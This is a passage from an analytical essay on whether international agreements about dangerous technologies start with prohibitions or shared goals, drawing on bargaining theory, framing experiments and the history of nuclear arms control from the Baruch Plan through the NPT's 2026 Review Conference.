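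A more serious problem is that governments choose rules, not outcomes. Suppose accidents happen only in private laboratories, so preventing them means replacing the private market with national programmes. State A values a private market at 10, national programmes at 6 and an accident at −100. If the private market carries a 2 per cent risk of an accident, its expected value to A is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8. A will refuse to ban private laboratories, even though it ranks an accident last. It would accept the ban only if it thought the risk was above about 3.6 per cent. The three states therefore need to agree about probabilities as well as which outcomes are worst.

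The example's conclusion also depends on the rankings it assumes. If the rankings in the table were reversed, the three states would share their two favourite outcomes and disagree about what to avoid, and they would find it easier to agree on a goal. Smallpox eradication was closer to that pattern, since every country could want the disease gone.

Sunstein's theory favours agreement on particulars, which can be aims as well as prohibitions, so it gives no reason to prefer prohibitions. He opened the lectures published as *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with John Stuart Mill's observation that people who differ in their ultimate standard often agree on "secondary ends". Rawls's principles of justice also include an affirmative aim, fair equality of opportunity.

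The advantage of the prohibition in the table is that it rules out only two of the five futures, while choosing one goal rules out four. But a broad enough goal can leave just as many open. A promise to develop the technology "through markets, national programmes or joint work" permits the same three futures as a promise to avoid an arms race and a mass-casualty accident.

### Dividing the gains

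States that agree on an aim may still fight over how to divide the benefits. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that this was the main problem in international communications. Many arrangements would have left every state better off than having none, but states disagreed about which to choose. Economists call the best of these arrangements the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Where powerful states could act alone, as in broadcasting and satellite observation, they did so, and no common rules developed. States did create rules for the radio spectrum, because without them they would have jammed each other's signals, but power influenced whose interests the rules served.

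States have to divide up restrictions as well as gains, which weakens Krasner's argument as an explanation for why restrictions come first. That explanation assumes that affirmative goals create gains to divide and restrictions only prevent losses. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) points out that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty, in arms control as much as in trade, and that states will prefer different versions. They have to bargain over which version to adopt before they can enforce it.

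Consider two states that want to end an arms race. A has 100 missiles and B has 20.

| Rule | A must scrap | B must scrap | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present numbers | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal cap of 50 | 50 | 0; it may build 30 | 0, once B has built up to the cap |
| Total ban | 100 | 20 | 0 |

All three rules stop the race, and both states may prefer any of them to no agreement. But A will hold out for the freeze and B for the cap, and their shared fear of a war gives them no basis for choosing among the rules.

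Earlier theorists had emphasised that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a state that cheats has more to lose. In his second argument, Fearon showed that the same expectation also gives states a reason to bargain harder. Suppose one version of a treaty is worth 2 a year to a state, another is worth 3, and neither brings any benefit until the talks end. Over H years, accepting the worse version at once yields 2H. Holding out for d years and then winning the better version yields 3(H − d), which is more as long as d is less than a third of H. A state that expects the issue to matter for three years should therefore hold out for less than one, while a state that expects it to matter for thirty could hold out for almost ten.

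This reasoning suggests that permanent schemes for sharing benefits will be slow to negotiate. But governments usually intend weapons bans to be permanent too, and Fearon himself applies the theory to the arms competition of the early Cold War. The bargaining argument therefore supports a distinction between lasting and temporary agreements more clearly than one between goals and restrictions.

Some evidence suggests that states can agree on joint restraint fairly easily and then fail to keep it. Drezner (2000) examined economic sanctions, in which several countries agree to limit trade with a target, and concluded that they fail because of enforcement problems rather than bargaining problems. Firms evade the sanctions for profit, and governments backslide. But sanctions are easier to reverse than a treaty that dismantles an arsenal, so by Fearon's logic states had less reason to bargain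 hard over them.

States may also care about how their gains compare with those of others. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. If a joint project gives A 4 and B 6, its value to A is 4 − 2k, and A refuses once k is above 2. Avoiding a disaster that would cost each state 10 is worth 10 to A whatever k is, because there is no gap. Grieco's formula thus seems to favour restrictions that benefit both states equally, but a restriction can also create a gap. If A leads in the technology and a ban costs it 8 while costing B nothing, A nets 2 and B nets 10. The ban is then worth 2 − 8k to A, which refuses once k exceeds 0.25.

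Later work narrowed the conditions under which relative gains matter. Duncan Snidal (1991) argued that the concern is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as more states join, because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain ground on the others. Robert Powell (1991) argued that a state need not care about relative gains for their own sake, but has reason to worry when a partner could turn its larger gain into military force and use that force with little loss to itself. Both conditions hold most clearly in arms talks between two great powers. Relative gains should therefore be a greater obstacle to many restrictions against grave risks than to ordinary trade or development projects.

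### Clear lines

A rule can also attract agreement because everyone can see what it forbids. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), asked why neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Each side might have favoured a different answer, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence. The rule "no gas" raised none of these questions, so each side could expect the other to recognise it without discussion.

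Schelling called such a solution a focal point, an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. In one informal experiment, 45 people each played one of two opposing commanders and, without communicating, drew on a map the line their troops would hold. If the two lines overlapped, the armies would fight. The map had roads, houses and other landmarks but only one river, and 28 of the 45 drew their line exactly along it. Schelling concluded that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree.

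In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length on the blog Isegoria, Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in the Korean War. He argued that zero is the only clear limit, because if one side may use ten, there is no obvious reason why it may not use eleven, and once it has attacked one exceptional target, a second will seem almost as justified.

Schelling's evidence is mostly about opponents who can't negotiate freely, whereas diplomats drafting a treaty have time, lawyers and maps. Schelling acknowledged that, with enough of these, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Schelling argued that focal points still mattered in open talks, but affirmative goals can have them too. In one of Schelling's examples, governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the relief agency that the Allies founded in 1943, and settled on the conspicuous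 figure of 1 per cent of each contributor's gross national product.

The most conspicuous rule may also favour one side, and Schelling thought some of the more complicated limits on gas might have been fairer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. To comply, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

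The INF Treaty is also the usual example of why a total ban can be easier to verify than a limit. If a type of missile is banned, an inspector who finds one has found a violation, whereas checking a limit of 500 requires counting them all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, lists what earlier treaties with Moscow required to check numerical limits. The parties needed rules for how many warheads to count for each type of missile, and they had to leave test-flight data unencrypted and exchange recordings of it. Inspectors watched the gates of missile factories around the clock and observed the destruction of missiles and launchers.

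But the ban on intermediate-range missiles also needed much of this machinery. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that the treaty was the first to let American inspectors onto Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors into American facilities. Inspectors had to monitor the factory at Votkinsk in Russia because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* explains that the right to inspect ended after 13 years, although the ban had no end date.

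The later dispute over the treaty was about its boundary. From 2014 the US State Department reported every year that Russia was in violation, and American officials eventually identified the missile. Russia did not deny that the missile existed. A senior official in Moscow maintained that its range did not exceed 500 kilometres, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*. Finding the missile could not settle the dispute, because a ban on a class of missiles still depends on a limit that defines the class, in this case its range. A total ban also requires more certainty about compliance than a high limit does, because ten hidden missiles matter much more when each side is supposed to have none than when each may keep 500.

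Clarity is therefore an advantage for prohibitions that follow an existing line everyone can observe, such as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. It helps much less when negotiators have to invent the boundary.

### Losses, gains and framing

Psychologists offer a different reason for the ordering claim. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that a loss counted about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Political scientists, including Robert Jervis and Jack Levy, have used the theory to explain why governments fight harder to keep what they have than to acquire something new.

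Suppose a government weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. It would refuse to give up something worth 50 for a benefit of 100, because the sacrifice would feel like 112.5. It would make the same sacrifice to avert a loss of 100, because that loss would feel like 225. It would agree even more readily if it did not yet have the capability it was giving up, because a forgone gain would weigh only 50. Loss aversion therefore predicts that prohibitions will be easiest to agree on before anyone has the technology. The ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit fits this prediction, because neither superpower had stationed any there.

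The same theory points to a difficulty, because people who face a certain loss often gamble to avoid it. For a government that has already deployed a technology, a ban is a certain loss and the disaster is only a possible one, so it may prefer to risk the disaster. Governments can also disagree about the reference point. One may see a ban as protection against disaster, while another sees it as the loss of its future industry.

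An experiment by the economist James Andreoni, published in 1995, raises a further doubt. The working paper, *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994), describes 80 economics students playing ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each player divided 60 tokens between a private account, where a token earned its owner 1 cent, and a group account, where it earned every member half a cent. Each player earned 150 cents in a round if everyone gave everything and 60 if nobody gave anything. But whatever the others gave, a player earned the most by giving nothing.

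Half the students read instructions that described giving to the group account as a benefit to the others. The other half read that each token they kept in the private account would cost every other player half a cent, and they received 120 cents automatically in each round to make up the difference. The payoffs were identical. If x is what a player keeps and g is what the player gives, the first description of the payoff is:

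x + ½g + ½ × (the total the four others give)

Because each of the others gives 60 minus what they keep, this equals:

x + ½g + 120 − ½ × (the total the four others keep)

| | "Giving helps others" | "Keeping harms others" |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens given, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| First round | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Players giving nothing, average per round | 34.5% | 63.5% |

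Players gave about twice as much when the instructions described a chance to do good. Confusion probably doesn't explain the gap, since only one of the 80 players failed a test of the incentives afterwards. Andreoni concluded that the satisfaction of helping others is a stronger motive than the discomfort of harming them.

Later experiments mostly found the same effect, but it was smaller or more conditional. *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle* (Park, 2000) found it mainly among people with individualistic values and hardly at all among cooperative ones. *Doing good or doing harm* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2014) attributed part of the effect to players in the taking version having no option to give, although adding an option to take also made people more selfish. *Four Classic Public Goods Experiments* (Eckel, Harwell and Castillo, 2015) repeated the original experiment and three others with a doctoral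 class. Most results showed the original pattern, but every effect was smaller and some were no longer statistically significant.

A related set of experiments compares creating a shared resource with refraining from taking from an existing one, which is closer to the difference between a goal and a restriction. Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer (1986) found that people cooperated more when they had to refrain. *Reciprocity and the tragedies of maintaining and providing the commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) found the opposite, with very low cooperation more likely when people had to maintain a resource by not taking from it. Their 2022 paper reported that fewer people in that situation matched others' cooperation and more free-rode.

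The largest of these studies suggests that the difference may disappear when people think carefully. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, tested 3,653 people in groups of four. Without a time limit, players gave an average of 6.58 tokens out of 10 to a shared fund, and left 6.12 in a fund that already existed. In a second study, the gap was 7.2 percentage points when players had to decide within five seconds, but only 1.3 when they had to wait at least ten. Governments spend months or years on a treaty, so this result is a reason to expect little of this effect in diplomacy.

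None of the experiments tests whether people are loss-averse about a disaster. In Andreoni's negative version, players read about harm to other people, not a catastrophe that would also hit them. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that people naturally find a duty not to harm others more appealing than an invitation to help them.

### Vague goals are cheap to sign

The main reason to expect the opposite order is that a government risks almost nothing by signing a vague goal. Suppose a government would gain goodwill worth s by signing a text and lose c by honouring it, and q is the chance that others could hold it to its word. It gains overall by signing if s is greater than qc. Let s be 1. If the government would lose 10 by honouring a ban, and there is an even chance that others could enforce it, the expected loss is 5, so the government does not sign. It might lose 100 by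 fully honouring a promise that a technology will benefit all humanity. But if the chance that anyone could prove a breach is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.1, so the government signs.

Constitution-making shows the same tendency. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. People who disagree deeply can adopt the same abstract phrase because each expects to interpret it in their own way. Sunstein considers this second kind of agreement crucial to making constitutions, while agreement on particulars matters more for life under an existing one. If treaties develop in the same way, the broad aim comes first and the specific prohibition later.

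It is easier to write a goal that commits nobody to anything than to write such a prohibition. A goal can set a direction without specifying the amount, the deadline or who pays, while a prohibition usually has to specify an act before anyone can obey it. A goal that does include an amount, as the UNRRA formula did, loses this advantage. Prohibitions can also be vague, as when the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" without defining it.

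Even vague goals can be hard to agree on. A government that expects others to cite a text against it for decades has reason to argue over every word, as Fearon's account of long-lasting agreements would predict. Poorer countries may also refuse to sign a general promise of benefits if they suspect it will replace a specific one.

A precise prohibition shows at once who will lose by it. It may take away a weapon that only some states have, or prevent latecomers from acquiring what the leaders keep, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with its unequal duties. Critics of Shklar make a related complaint that a politics devoted to avoiding the worst is complacent, although Hall argues in *Complacent and Conservative?* that they misread Shklar and that attention to cruelty can help the weak. A state without a technology may object in much the same way when the states that already have it propose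 to discuss only its dangers. It can ask for a share of the benefits in return for its restraint, and then neither the restriction nor the goal comes first.

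## Nuclear technology: restraint in exchange for benefits

In political science, issue linkage means negotiating two or more issues together, so that a state can give way on one and gain on another. Governments have repeatedly tried this with nuclear technology, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and many countries without nuclear weapons wanted reactors.

### How linkage makes or breaks a deal

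The most publicized issue linkages of the 1970s were attempts by powerful countries to use their strength on one issue to win concessions on another. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) uses the economics of exchange to explain a different kind, which leaves every party better off. Suppose State A has nuclear weapons, State B does not, and they are considering three proposals.

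| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B renounces nuclear weapons | 6 | −3 |
| A shares civilian technology | −2 | 5 |
| A disarms | −7 | 4 |
| Renunciation and technology together | 4 | 2 |
| All three together | −3 | 6 |

Suppose state A has nuclear weapons and state B does not. B would not renounce nuclear weapons without access to A's nuclear technology, and A would not share the technology without that renunciation, but both would accept the exchange. If B then insists that A also disarm, A rejects the deal. Sebenius (1983) analysed both effects in *Negotiation arithmetic*. Adding or removing an issue can create, shrink or destroy a zone of possible agreement, which is the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal.

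There is some evidence that linkage works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. The study included failed negotiations, so it avoids the error of counting only successes. But the finding may not carry over to nuclear agreements, because a state that renounces a weapon in return for technology usually trusts the other governments less than allies trust each other.

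Linkage can also discourage free-riding if the benefit goes only to members. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, compared what a state gets inside a linked agreement with what it gets outside. Suppose a state gains 10 by joining others in restraint and 13 by staying out while the others show restraint. Membership also brings technology worth 5. If outsiders cannot get the technology, joining is worth 15 and staying out 13, so the state joins. If outsiders can buy a version worth 3 elsewhere, staying out is worth 16 and the state no longer has an incentive to join.

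Carraro and Marchiori add that linking two issues can reduce the number of states that cooperate on the second, so governments may prefer to keep the issues separate. For example, a country that sells reactors loses customers if it sells only to states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over sequence in 1946

The first international texts on nuclear technology called for benefits and restrictions together. In December 1945 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 by unanimously adopting its first resolution, 1(I). The Assembly asked the commission for proposals on exchanging basic scientific information for peaceful ends, controlling atomic energy, eliminating atomic weapons, and establishing safeguards such as inspection. The commission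 was to work in stages, each building confidence for the next, but the Assembly did not settle which task belonged in which stage.

In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, an American advisory group explained that the tasks would be hard to separate because weapons and civilian uses depended on "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The group therefore wanted an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the industry itself, from uranium mines onwards, and to promote the safer uses. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version of the plan to the commission on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal five days later.

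| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | States set up the authority and accept its control and inspections | States ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Later step | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | States work out a system of control |
| Veto over punishing violators | No | Yes |
| Who takes the early risk | The Soviet Union, which opens its industry while the United States still has the bomb | The United States, which gives up the bomb before it can check on anyone else |

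The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons and use atomic energy peacefully. They disagreed about the order in which each would have to act, which is different from the order in which they signed promises. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent.

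The sequence was only part of the problem. The Soviet government was already working on its own bomb, which it first tested in August 1949, and it objected to foreign control of its industry. Even so, the episode suggests that a shared fear does not make a prohibition an easy first step. It doesn't support starting with shared goals either, because the effort to develop atomic energy internationally failed along with the ban.

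### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

When President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he deliberately put cooperation first. Governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would find uses for it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He argued that the plan could begin without the suspicion that any attempt to design a worldwide inspection system would raise. This reverses the reasoning behind the ordering claim, because in 1953 the shared benefit looked easier to agree on than the restriction, which required inspections that neither side would accept.

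The Soviet government at first refused to discuss the proposed International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until states renounced the use of nuclear weapons, but it later dropped that condition. An international conference approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and the Statute entered into force in July 1957.

Article II of the Statute directs the agency to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. States that receive help for a project must promise not to use it for those purposes and must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion. The Statute does not require states to give up weapons they have or to refrain from building them with their own materials. It therefore combines a general goal with a restriction that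 applies only to states that take the help.

The two parts also had a common purpose. According to Brown's *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (2012), the agency's creators meant it to improve security by reducing the incentives to seek nuclear weapons. Its staff have carried out both safeguards and technical cooperation ever since, though governments disagree about the balance between them. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* argues that states committed to preventing proliferation have overemphasised safeguards. It also argues that some governments in the Global South have distanced themselves from the agency because they cannot see what it offers them.

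### Narrow restrictions from 1959 to 1967

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste on the continent. It also guarantees freedom of scientific research and commits the parties to share their results. All twelve had worked there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint research programme, and the treaty let them continue. Under the rule for mixed agreements, the treaty counts as a tie between risk restrictions and shared goals, although the countries were already cooperating before they agreed to the ban.

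The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It reduced the risk of a misunderstanding, but it counts as neither a risk restriction nor a shared goal, because it did not restrict either side or promote a use of nuclear technology.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was the first binding nuclear agreement to consist almost entirely of a restriction. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried for years to ban all tests. The talks stalled partly over inspections, which seemed necessary because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from its own territory,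 so the negotiators banned those tests and left out underground ones, a clear case of what Sebenius called subtracting an issue.

Leaving out underground tests also limited how much the treaty restrained testing. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, almost all underground. France and China, which wanted to develop their own weapons, refused to sign.

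In February 1967, Latin American states opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature. It bans the testing, manufacture, acquisition and stationing of nuclear weapons across the region. Article 17 preserves each party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not oblige anyone to supply the technology, so the treaty counts as a restriction. Most of the region's governments gave up little by accepting the ban. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear industries in the region, did not bring the treaty fully into force for themselves until 1994. Miller lists both among the countries that at some point pursued nuclear weapons.

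### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, is the best-known package deal on nuclear technology. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all other states.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
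| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them | Restriction |
| II | All other members | Not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Restriction |
| III | All other members; all suppliers | Accept IAEA safeguards; export nuclear material and equipment to states without weapons only under safeguards | Neither; it checks the restrictions |
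| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information | Affirmative goal |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament | Restriction in aim, but only a duty to negotiate |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons gives up the option of having them (Article II) and accepts inspections (Article III). In return, it is promised access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations by the five recognised nuclear powers about their own arsenals. It also gets some assurance that its neighbours will remain without nuclear weapons, which for many governments was the largest benefit.

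The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with the restriction, and broader commitments were added during negotiations. In December 1961, the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967 that contained the bans and recognised a right to peaceful use, but had no article on disarmament. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for a duty to negotiate disarmament and a stronger duty to share technology, and the superpowers accepted versions of both. The superpowers had agreed on the restriction first because they gained from it and gave up little, but the states that had to give something up would not accept the restriction alone.

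Broken promises of restraint are also easier to prove than broken promises to share benefits. Inspectors can find undeclared plutonium, but they can't show that a government has failed to facilitate the fullest possible exchange. States without weapons also began their restraint when they joined, while disarmament was left for later talks, so they had less to bargain with when those talks came.

### Who says the trade was not honoured

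Many governments without nuclear weapons, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, argue that the nuclear powers have broken the bargain on disarmament. The International Court of Justice strengthened their case in a 1996 advisory opinion, which found unanimously that states must both pursue and complete disarmament negotiations. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

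The nuclear powers reply that Article VI requires negotiation but sets no deadline, and that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Historians have also questioned whether the treaty was a simple exchange. A scholarly forum, H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), describes the familiar account, in which states gave up the bomb in return for disarmament and civilian technology, and the United States in particular failed to deliver. It argues that "the story was not so simple", because the two superpowers colluded against proliferation without any noble goal. This undermines the idea that Washington and Moscow ever intended a fair exchange, but it does not show that the other signatories were wrong to rely on the text.

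Developing countries have also long objected that export controls on enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material, withhold part of what Article IV promised. Access was a weak reward for joining because outsiders could get it too, which made it only partly excludable in Carraro and Marchiori's terms. For the treaty's first two decades, many suppliers would sell to a non-member that accepted safeguards on the imported items alone. Miller records that the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities in 1978, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of exporters, did so only in 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the treaty.

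Members have also accused each other of breaking the restrictions. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a joint document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended without one on 22 May, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward because there was clearly no consensus.

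Viet named paragraph 15 as a very important reason. The paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". As a member, Iran already has that duty under Article II, so the paragraph added no restriction. Iran refused to let the document single it out, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Diplomats told the association's reporters that the American delegation had insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation, instead blamed the actions of the United States and Israel in an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*.

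Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also caused each of the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2022 the issue was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2015 it was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Middle East issue has been hard to set aside because it was part of an earlier bargain. In 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years, they made it permanent alongside a resolution calling for such a zone. Linking the two helped to secure the extension, but it also contributed to the deadlock in 2015.

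The 2026 document might have failed even without the paragraph on Iran. Viet said more than one section posed difficulties, and in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, and members still express general support for all three.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

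Eisenhower chose to promote nuclear energy first, which may have helped states to build weapons. India is the standard example. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Nuclear exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found statistically that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for help that suppliers considered innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. The proposed explanation is that civilian help makes a weapons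 programme cheaper, so a government may start one in response to a threat that would not otherwise have led it to do so.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out although it is the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found that countries receiving aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This result is closely relevant to the ordering claim because the IAEA also inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

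Suppliers do not choose recipients at random, which makes it very hard to infer cause from correlation. Fuhrmann found that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's earlier dissertation, also found that concern about spreading weapons had little effect on their choices. A country with dangerous neighbours may attract help and want a bomb for the same reason. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

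Other scholars disputed which kind of help mattered. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's own research focuses on sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs and enrichment and reprocessing technology. Hymans (2011) went further in a study of Yugoslavia under Tito, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Yugoslavia considered a bomb but, in the data Miller uses, never took major steps towards one.

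Miller's study is the most thorough challenge. It tests whether countries with nuclear power reactors were more likely to start weapons programmes, using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Country's situation in a given year | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
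| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

The upper comparison suggests that reactors make no difference to the risk or even reduce it. The lower one suggests that they more than double it, though if they had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. That result also depends on four programmes, including Iran's, which began while the war with Iraq had halted work on the country's reactor.

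Miller then ran nine statistical models, some of which controlled for a country's wealth, industry, alliances and conflicts. In seven, nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant at the 95 per cent level in any of the nine. In the model least favourable to Miller's argument, after controlling for wealth and industry, countries with reactors had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. At a base rate of 0.20 per cent a year, that would raise the risk over forty years from about 8 to about 11 per cent. Countries with industrial economies had more than seven times the odds of those without.

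The study also compared how often countries that pursued nuclear weapons succeeded. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme when their pursuit ended or was last recorded got the bomb (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (37.5 per cent). Moving North Korea into the first group changes the rates to 50 and 28.5 per cent, so the figures can't support a firm conclusion either way. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for the tests to have much statistical power.

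Much of the apparent conflict between Miller and Fuhrmann comes from what they measured. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a power reactor. Miller counted power reactors but not research reactors, including the kind that India used. Both could be right if training and research equipment make weapons easier to build, while a large commercial power industry brings pressures that offset its technical contribution.

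Miller identifies two such pressures. A country with power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, whereas Israel and North Korea, which had no energy programme, were able to start weapons work in secret. A country with power reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated nuclear power plants but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others depended on imports.

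These pressures exist largely because suppliers attached conditions to their exports. Miller's evidence therefore supports trading access for restraint more than it supports promoting the technology first and restricting it later. None of the studies compares a world that began with promotion to one that began with a ban, and the failure of 1946 makes it doubtful that a ban was achievable.

### Nuclear safety as a later strand

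International law on reactor accidents developed separately from the law on weapons, and much later. The IAEA could set safety standards from 1957, but states did not generally have to follow them at home. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other commits states to help each other in a nuclear emergency. Notification is a form of reporting and counts as neither a risk restriction nor an affirmative goal. Emergency help counts as an affirmative goal, like the rescue of astronauts in the Outer Space Treaty.

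The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in June 1994. Its members must keep their regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, and must shut down an unsafe plant as soon as is practical if they cannot improve it. The convention is a restriction, but a shallow one, because it sets no numerical limits and relies on members to review each other's reports. The article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished cited nuclear safety as a field that began with narrow risk reduction. This fairly describes the conventions, since a duty to report preceded broader duties to prevent accidents, but by 1986 governments had already been promoting nuclear power together for nearly thirty years.

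### The order under each coding rule

| Rule | Earliest agreement that counts | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declarations by the main rivals | Moscow communiqué, December 1945, then resolution 1(I) | Tie |
| Treaties, counting every working provision | IAEA Statute, 1956 | Tie |
| Treaties, ignoring conditions that apply only to states receiving aid | IAEA Statute, 1956 | Affirmative goal |
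| Treaties, leaving out all ties | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Restriction |
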